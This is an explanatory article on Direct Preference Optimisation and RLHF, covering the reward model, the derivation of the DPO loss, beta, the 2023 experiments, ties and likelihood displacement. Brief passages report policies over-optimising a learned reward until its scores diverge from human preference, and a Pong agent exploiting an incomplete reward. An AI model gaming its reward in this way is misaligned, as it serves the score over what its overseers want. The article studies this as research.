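# Direct Preference Optimisation, its need for preference data, and learning from failed attempts

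## How language models are trained from comparisons

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler route to the goal of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate network to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO starts from the same comparisons and pursues the same mathematical objective, but skips the scoring network. This makes training much simpler, but the method depends heavily on how many pairs it has and whether a failed attempt can be paired with a better one.

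### Probabilities over whole answers

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two. The answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long answers have very small probabilities (two hundred tokens at 0.9 each come to less than one in a billion), so researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. They call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does.

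A language model trained only on large amounts of text has learned only to continue text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. People, or nowadays stronger models, write good answers to a collection of prompts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of those answers more probable given what comes before it. Usually only the answer's tokens count in this training, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert puts a more recent figure at around a million.

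Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every example in its data. The data has no answers labelled as bad and no rankings of passable answers, and somebody has to be able to write the good answers.

### Why people compare answers

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says the reason for collecting preferences is that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using about 900 human comparisons of one- to two-second video clips, without anyone having to work out how to perform a backflip with that body.

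Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, because people gave comparisons more consistently. They also tested perfect scores taken directly from the simulator. On the robotics tasks, a network trained to predict comparisons still did much better than one trained to predict the scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

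Two newer studies found that human judgements were more reliable when experts compared items than when they scored them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts judge the same Chinese paintings both in pairs and with ratings from 1 to 5. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts reached 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, because one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3. The gap was wider in law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated legal work at three intended levels of quality and had practising lawyers judge it. Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than scoring against a rubric did (an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150), and took less than half the time. A rubric is a checklist of criteria with points attached, so the study didn't quite test comparisons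 against a simple overall mark, but its results also favour comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues stress that comparisons lack an absolute scale. The label is the same whether the winner of a pair is excellent or merely less bad than the loser.

The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People don't fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and agreed with their earlier choices 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better", but 59% where they had said "slightly better", which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that the strength of a preference carries information. Developers usually discard that information by reducing each judgement to a preference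 pair, which records which answer was chosen and which was rejected, but not the margin.

### From verdicts to rewards

Turning a pile of verdicts into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce verdicts. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

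The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 judgements in 100 will favour A. Equal rewards give 50, and a difference of 3 gives about 95. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap in points predicting how often one player beats another.

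The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same verdicts as rewards of 2 and 1. This shows again that the rewards have no absolute scale.

The model is a convenient simplification of how people judge answers. It assumes that one number captures an answer's worth, but Lambert points out that real preferences shift with context and framing, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The model also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap in worth between two answers grows, whereas human raters misclick and lose concentration at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

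### The two stages of RLHF

The first stage fits an explicit reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one score. Ouyang and colleagues started from their fine-tuned language model, took off the layer that produces token probabilities, and trained what remained to output a single number. Their dataset held 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs; a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, training reduces the loss

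−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the network already puts the chosen answer ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the rejected answer ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31, so the pairs it ranks wrongly have the largest effect on its weights.

Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process all the pairs from each prompt together. The number of pairs can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 70% of those made by other labellers. The labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate.

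In the second stage, the reward model replaces the human raters. The policy generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training moves the policy towards answers that score well. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in this stage had no human labels. Once trained, the reward model can score as many new answers as the budget allows.

The policy doesn't simply chase the score, though. It maximises, on average over prompts,

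(average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, normally the fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy. The estimate is the average, over many answers written by the policy, of the answer's log probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. An answer that the policy has made twice as likely contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The number β scales the penalty, so at β = 0.1 that doubling reduces the reward by 0.07. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation, which applies the penalty to each token as the policy writes it and gives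 the reward once, at the end.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those it was trained on, and a policy optimised hard against it will start to produce other kinds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported this effect. Training a summariser against its reward model improved the summaries at first, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences.

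It's less clear how much the penalty itself contributes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments where a second, "gold" reward model replaced human judges. Quality, as scored by the gold model, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve quality at a given distance, so it worked much like ending training early. The paper notes that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

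### What a policy-gradient method does with a score

A score measures how good an answer was, but doesn't show which words to change. The words are also picked at random, so ordinary calculus can't trace the score back through them to the model's weights. Policy-gradient methods get around this by sampling an answer, looking at its score, and adjusting the weights to make the answer's tokens more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was bad.

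"Good" here means better than a baseline, such as the average score for several answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first answer gets a push of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. This kind of training therefore learns from failures, but crudely. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the simpler algorithms apply the same push to every token in an answer, so a correct step in a failed answer becomes less likely along with the mistake.

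Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, adds an extra network that estimates the expected reward at each token, so updates can differ from one token to the next. It also adds a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction from its value when the policy generated the answer. This limits how far a batch that scored well by chance can shift the model.

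### Attempts, verifiers and where the data come from

A trajectory is one complete attempt by the model. It may be a written answer or, when the model works as an agent, a sequence of actions and observations, such as opening a file, reading it, changing a line and running the tests. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether the attempt succeeded. It may run a set of tests on code or compare a mathematical answer with the known result. A verifier can replace the reward model in the second stage of RLHF, with the same policy-gradient algorithms. This usually leaves the policy less to exploit, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* that developers often reduce or drop the KL penalty in that setting.

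A failed trajectory is an attempt that a verifier, environment or judge marks as unsuccessful. The mark covers the whole attempt, so an agent that takes thirty sensible steps towards fixing a bug and then ruins the work with its last command gets the same zero as an agent that never found the right file.

The source of an attempt also matters. On-policy data come from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, while off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a much older version, a different model or a person. PPO learns from on-policy data. DPO in its original form learns from a fixed set of pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues expected users to draw on public datasets, which often came from someone else's model.

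Stored data become outdated as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On the video game Pong, the resulting reward model captured only part of the goal, so the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements.

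### Rejection sampling

The simplest way to learn from a mixture of good and bad attempts is to discard the bad ones. Rejection sampling does this without a policy gradient. It generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model or verifier, and keeps the best for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the top answer for every prompt leaves five of the twenty answers. This rule drops the second-best answer to the third prompt, which scores 0.7, but keeps the best answer to the fifth, which scores 0.6. Keeping the five highest scores overall would avoid this, but the third prompt would then supply two answers and the fifth none, which tilts the training data towards easy prompts. Real runs discard a far larger share, since Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and keeping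 one of each means dropping at least nine in ten.

When a verifier filters a model's attempts, the model trains only on those that pass. The failures are discarded, although DPO could use them as the rejected responses in preference pairs. The most information is lost on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average, and gets twenty tries at it, it will have no correct solution to train on about four times in five.

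## How DPO replaces the reward model with a loss on pairs

RLHF trains a reward model first because its second stage needs a reward to optimise. Rafailov and colleagues showed that this second stage has a closed-form solution, which gives the best policy for any reward. The same equation can be rearranged to recover the reward from the best policy, up to a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so training can fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

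### The best policy for a given reward

For one prompt, the second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises the average, over the policy's own answers y, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y)).

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, π(y) is its probability under the policy and ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The average of the log ratio is the KL divergence. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, goes through the algebra one line at a time. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the task is now to minimise the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms merge into

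log( π(y) / [ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The average of this would be another KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because the reference probabilities no longer add up to 1 after the multiplication by exp(r(y)/β). Dividing each of them by their total repairs this. The total is called the normalising term or partition function:

Z(x) = the sum, over every possible answer y, of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

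where x is the prompt. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ opt) − log Z(x), with

opt(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so changing the policy can only affect the divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore opt, the reference model reweighted towards answers with high rewards.

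Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers, and β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy's probability | log(best / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.793, which is Z(x), and dividing each entry by Z(x) gives the fifth column. Answer C goes from the least likely to the most likely. Its probability would be 0.80 with β at 0.5, but only 0.23 with β at 10, which penalises drifting from the reference model far more heavily.

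For real answers, the sum Z(x) has too many terms to compute. It has one term for each possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different answers of a hundred tokens. Even estimating the sum takes a lot of compute, so evaluating the formula directly is not a practical way to find the best policy.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for opt(y) and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

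r(y) = β log(opt(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z(x).

For answer C in the table, that is 0.973 + 1.027 = 2, as it should be. Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it has the same value for every answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in a difference the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. C minus B, for example, is 0.973 − (−0.027) = 1, the correct gap, and the calculation never touches Z(x). This leaves

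P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(opt(A) / ref(A)) − β log(opt(B) / ref(B)) ).

The best policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts the weights until these predictions fit the labels. The loss for one preference pair is

−log σ( β log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected)) ).

This is the loss that RLHF uses to train its reward model, except that the implicit reward, β log(π(y) / ref(y)), replaces the score from a separate network. The implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model, and negative for answers that training has made less likely. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* points out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, DPO does learn a reward model, which is the language model itself. The same derivation works for rankings of more than two answers,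 though developers use that version much less.

### What the equivalence theorem guarantees

Rafailov and colleagues proved that a reward written in this form can explain any preferences that a reward learned by an ordinary network could explain.

Two reward functions count as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same comparisons. They also have the same best policy, because the difference multiplies ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) and Z(x) by the same factor.

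The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Then every class of equivalent rewards contains a function of the form β log(π(y) / ref(y)) for some policy π. Any pattern of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to rankings, therefore has an implicit reward that produces it. The proof is that subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward leaves a function of this form, where π is the best policy for that reward. In the table, this subtraction turns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 into the values in the last column. Each class contains exactly one such function, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, and they no longer would if a constant were added to the function.

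The condition on the reference model is easy to meet, since a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. The phrase "for some policy" adds a condition that is harder to meet. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the full equivalence with RLHF needs a policy with a separately adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt. A real network has far too few parameters for this. If no setting of them reproduces the true reward, DPO finds the closest implicit reward the network can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

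Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ. The answers' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising the first answer's probability lowers the second's. At the start, θ is 0 and all three answers are equally likely. Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, and the second answer, which is the best of the three, becomes less likely. With β at 2, θ ends near 0.5 and the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The average true reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. Two-stage RLHF, given the correct reward, would never end with a lower average true reward than it started with.

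A model with one adjustable number greatly simplifies a network with billions. But the example has no labelling errors beyond the normal randomness of Bradley-Terry choices, and Gopalan and colleagues allow unlimited data, so collecting more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't help.

### How the gradient treats a pair

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Let m be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m), and the reference model's probabilities are constants that drop out. For one pair, the gradient is

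−β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Each training step moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's probability down. The first term in the bracket is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make on the chosen answer, and the second is the same kind of update in reverse. In practice the chosen answer's probability can still fall, provided the rejected answer's falls further.

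The factor σ(−m) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen answer's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Training normally starts with the policy identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and every loss is log 2, or about 0.69. After that, a pair has less effect on training as its margin grows.

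This weighting matters because training can otherwise keep lowering the rejected answer's log probability without limit. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen answer's log probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight. The resulting model produced nonsense when asked to summarise Reddit posts, including one output that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

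*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods besides DPO from the same period that train directly on ranked answers. One of them, SLiC-HF, penalises the policy until the chosen answer's log probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed amount, and adds ordinary supervised training on a good answer. Its ranking term doesn't use a reference model. SLiC-HF came out before DPO, and Lambert blames a mixture of luck and effectiveness for its failure to catch on.

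### One pair worked through

Take β = 0.1 and a pair with the following log probabilities.

| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

Training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as likely as it was (e²) and cut the rejected answer to about 37% of its former probability. The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the implicit reward implies a 57% chance that a rater would prefer the chosen answer. The loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The gradient weight is σ(−0.3), or about 0.43, down from 0.5. If the margin were −0.3 instead, the loss would be 0.85 and the weight 0.57.

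The margin measures improvement over the reference model, so it can be positive even when the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the reference model had given the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −44, and the policy gives them −48 and −45. The differences are again +2 and −1, so the margin, the loss and the weight are the same as before, but the rejected answer is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one under the policy.

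Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build an argument on cases like this. At the optimum, the gap between the log probabilities of the better and worse answers equals the reference model's gap plus the difference in reward divided by β. If the true rewards differ by 0.3 and β is 0.1, the gap rises by 3. If the reference model's gap is −6, the trained model's gap is −3, and the worse answer remains more probable. They conclude that DPO matches RLHF only when the reference model is already good enough. The condition they identify is real, but RLHF with the same penalty ends at the same policy, as they acknowledge. The example is therefore evidence against the objective that the two methods share more than against the derivation of DPO from RLHF.

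### What β controls

β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model in the RLHF objective, and it scales the margin between the preferred and rejected responses in the DPO loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how both roles come from the formula for the best policy.

The multiplier β in the loss can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. For the implicit reward to predict that 95% of raters will choose one answer, the margin has to reach 2.94. With β at 0.5, the policy gets there by shifting the difference in log probability between the two answers by about 6. With β at 0.1, it has to shift the difference by about 29, which is only about 0.15 per token in answers of 200 tokens. A smaller β therefore lets the same labels pull the policy further from its starting point, and may let it over-optimise.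 Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries.

Lambert describes the KL distance in DPO as static, because the dataset and β together determine the solution that training moves towards. Online reinforcement learning instead applies the KL penalty to newly sampled answers, and some runs adjust its strength during training.

That account concerns the exact solution, but β also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how far the policy moves before training stops. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at four values of β with the learning rate fixed. The KL divergence peaked at an intermediate value, reaching 0.83 per token with β at 0.002, compared with 0.54 with β at 0.01. At the lowest value, 0.0005, the policy stayed close to the reference model, although the usual reading predicts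 the most drift there.

Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that a pair stops having much effect once its gradient falls below some threshold. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-probability gap has magnitude β/2. If β is small enough, the gradient is below the threshold from the first step and the policy hardly moves. In the experiment, the first gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%. The peak was at a β far below the usual 0.1. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, and the effect is much less visible with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its own steps, until β is very small. So at ordinary settings, a smaller β should still mean more drift.

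Kruzhilov also finds that the loss depends only on the product of β and the log-probability gap, so a gap of 3 with β at 0.1 and a gap of 30 with β at 0.01 both give a loss of 0.55. Two runs with different values of β can therefore have almost identical loss curves even though one has drifted several times as far from the reference model as the other, so β can't be chosen by comparing their losses.

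### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first task was a controlled test of how well each method optimised the objective. GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening few words of a film review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The fine-tuned model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores determined which continuation was preferred in each of the six possible pairs.

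Because the true reward was available, they could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps, across 22 training runs that covered several methods and several levels of caution. DPO had the highest reward at every KL distance. It beat even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had no errors from a learned reward model, so its lower reward came from how well PPO optimised the objective. PPO is sensitive to many settings, however, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

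For the second task, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was trained to summarise Reddit posts using human comparisons from an earlier study. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries written by people. At temperature 0, where tokens are chosen without randomness, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%. At higher temperatures, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's declined much less.

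DPO's lead over PPO was modest and depended partly on the judge's prompt. Human raters who compared the two methods' summaries directly preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time with a prompt for concise summaries, but only 47% with a prompt about which summary covered the important points better. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because it matched human judgements more closely, while with the second GPT-4 tended to favour long, repetitive summaries.

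The dialogue task used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 conversations, each ending in a chosen and a rejected reply. No suitable fine-tuned model existed, so the reference model was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, fine-tuned on the chosen replies. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies in the test set. It did about as well as drawing 128 replies for every question and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was indirect. The only PPO model available for this dataset, released by another group, did no better than Pythia without fine-tuning, so the best-of-128 method served as a rough stand-in.

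In a final experiment, the models trained on Reddit posts summarised news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Against the summaries supplied with the articles, DPO had a win rate of 0.36 and PPO 0.26 at temperature 0, and 0.31 and 0.23 at temperature 0.25. Both methods lost most of the time, but DPO kept its lead even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts. Several later comparisons, however, have found reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO.

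### What DPO saves, and what it still needs

PPO usually uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates expected rewards. It also has to generate new answers throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no answers during training. Each step uses the log probabilities of two stored answers, and the loss takes about four lines of code. Since the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log probabilities once, before training. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

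These savings opened this kind of work to more groups. When DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. They didn't find settings that worked, in particular very low learning rates, until the autumn. Open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 were then trained with DPO. More recent open models, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained with DPO as one stage in a longer process. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most well-resourced laboratories now get higher peak performance by other means.

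DPO trains on the same kind of pairs as a reward model, so a person or a model still has to produce two answers to each prompt and judge between them. In most modern DPO training, another language model does the judging, which makes each label cheaper but doesn't remove the need for it. Standard DPO has no separate reward model to score new answers, so it can learn only from the comparisons in its dataset. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a trained policy could use its implicit reward to label new answers for itself.

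The derivation requires two answers to the same prompt so that their β log Z(x) terms cancel. If a verifier marks an answer as a failure and there is no other answer to that prompt, the term remains, and the DPO loss can't use the attempt.

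## What a preference pair teaches and what it leaves out

A preference label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information about two whole answers, and only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If 95% of raters would choose the same answer, a label carries about 0.29 bits on average. Rater error reduces this further. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, the rate expected if each independently picked the better answer about 84% of the time. A label that reliable carries at most 0.36 bits about which answer is better.

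Several of the experiments below use UltraFeedback, a public dataset that supplies about 61,000 pairs for DPO. The labels would fit in less than eight kilobytes. DPO also trains on the full text of the answers, which is far larger, but only the label indicates which answer to favour.

### What the label doesn't record

The label doesn't record how much better the winner was. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive how much this matters. Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. At the optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective, the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected one's equals the same ratio under the reference model, multiplied by

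(α / (1 − α))^(1/β).

With β at 0.1, a 60:40 split among raters multiplies the ratio by about 58, and a 90:10 split multiplies it by about 3.5 billion. Both splits usually appear in the training data as the same label, because most datasets have one rater per pair or include only the majority's choice. Asking more raters about each pair would fix this. Adding new pairs with one rater each helps less directly, because the network has to infer the split from judgements of similar answers.

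The label also ranks the two answers only against each other, so it can't show whether either is good. No number of extra comparisons would change that, but quality scores for each answer would.

A preference pair also doesn't record which part of an answer led to the preference. If both answers open with the same words, those tokens have the same probabilities in each and cancel out of the margin. From the first difference onwards, DPO gives every token in the pair the same weight. Like simpler policy-gradient methods, it therefore pushes down the probability of the sound steps in a rejected answer along with the mistakes. More pairs can slowly correct this, because sound steps will also appear in chosen answers, but labelling individual steps corrects it more directly.

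### Ties

Standard DPO has no label for two answers that are about equally good, so developers tend to throw such pairs away. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar answers, while Qwen2's developers paired the answers that a reward model ranked highest and lowest.

They tested the effect of keeping the near-ties in the data. They built about 16,000 pairs for Chinese-to-English translation by having a model write 32 translations of each sentence and scoring them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly better one as the nominal winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse at nearly every KL distance from the reference model. It also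 kept the policy closer to that model, which fits the formula above, since a 50:50 split leaves the reference model's ratio unchanged.

The remedy is to replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that allows ties. In the 1967 Rao-Kupper model, the probability that A wins is σ(r(A) − r(B) − a), where a is a threshold below which judges can't perceive a difference. With a at log 3, two equally good answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training on a tie then moves the margin towards zero. With this loss, adding tied pairs no longer hurt quality, and the policy reached similar quality at a smaller KL distance. It also recognised ties better. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of tied ones. The Rao-Kupper version, trained on both kinds, correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of tied ones.

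### Many policies fit the same pair

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. In the pair from the previous section, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −42 and the rejected one −44. The table shows the policy's original state and two ways training could continue.

| State of the policy | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
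|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −40 | −45 | +0.2 and −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Chosen answer rises | −38 | −48 | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Both answers fall | −50 | −60 | −0.8 and −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The last two rows have the same loss, but in the last one the chosen answer is about 3,000 times less likely than it was under the reference model. The margin has still improved because the rejected answer is about nine million times less likely. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other answers have become more likely, and the label doesn't show whether they are any good.

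Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier researchers had blamed drops in the chosen answer's probability on long answers, large datasets, limited model capacity or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues therefore tried the simplest case they could, training on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. Across three models and several pairs of tokens, the chosen token's probability dropped at some point in training by between 0.21 and 0.96, averaged over ten prompts. When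 OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Similar drops occurred without the fine-tuning stage.

### Why the opposite answer can gain

This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector (the sum of the products of matching entries), and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If the token vectors stay fixed, a training step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

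Suppose there are only three tokens and each vector has two entries. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector by (−2, 1) − (−2.5, −1) = (0.5, 2).

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | +1 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Never | (−2.5, −1) | −3.25 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

"No" is now about 70 times more likely relative to "Never" than before, so the loss has fallen. But the first entry, which represents negation here, almost cancelled in the subtraction, leaving a direction that matches "Yes" better than "No".

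For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). The score is the dot product of the two answers' summed hidden vectors, minus the dot product of the chosen answer's sum with itself. To test it, they ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

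Displacement may often be harmless, since DPO has made many models better at following instructions, but it did harm in a case of safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. The models already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

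### Remedies for displacement

Discarding most of the data was the most effective fix in that experiment. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, increased refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again, so adding pairs of the same kind would not have helped. Razin and colleagues also prove that extra pairs can lower a chosen answer's probability even when those pairs have distinct preferences. A different dataset, with human labels and answers from a wide range of models, caused no displacement.

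Another remedy is to add an ordinary supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss. This prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) similarly adds a penalty to encourage a high probability for the chosen answer.

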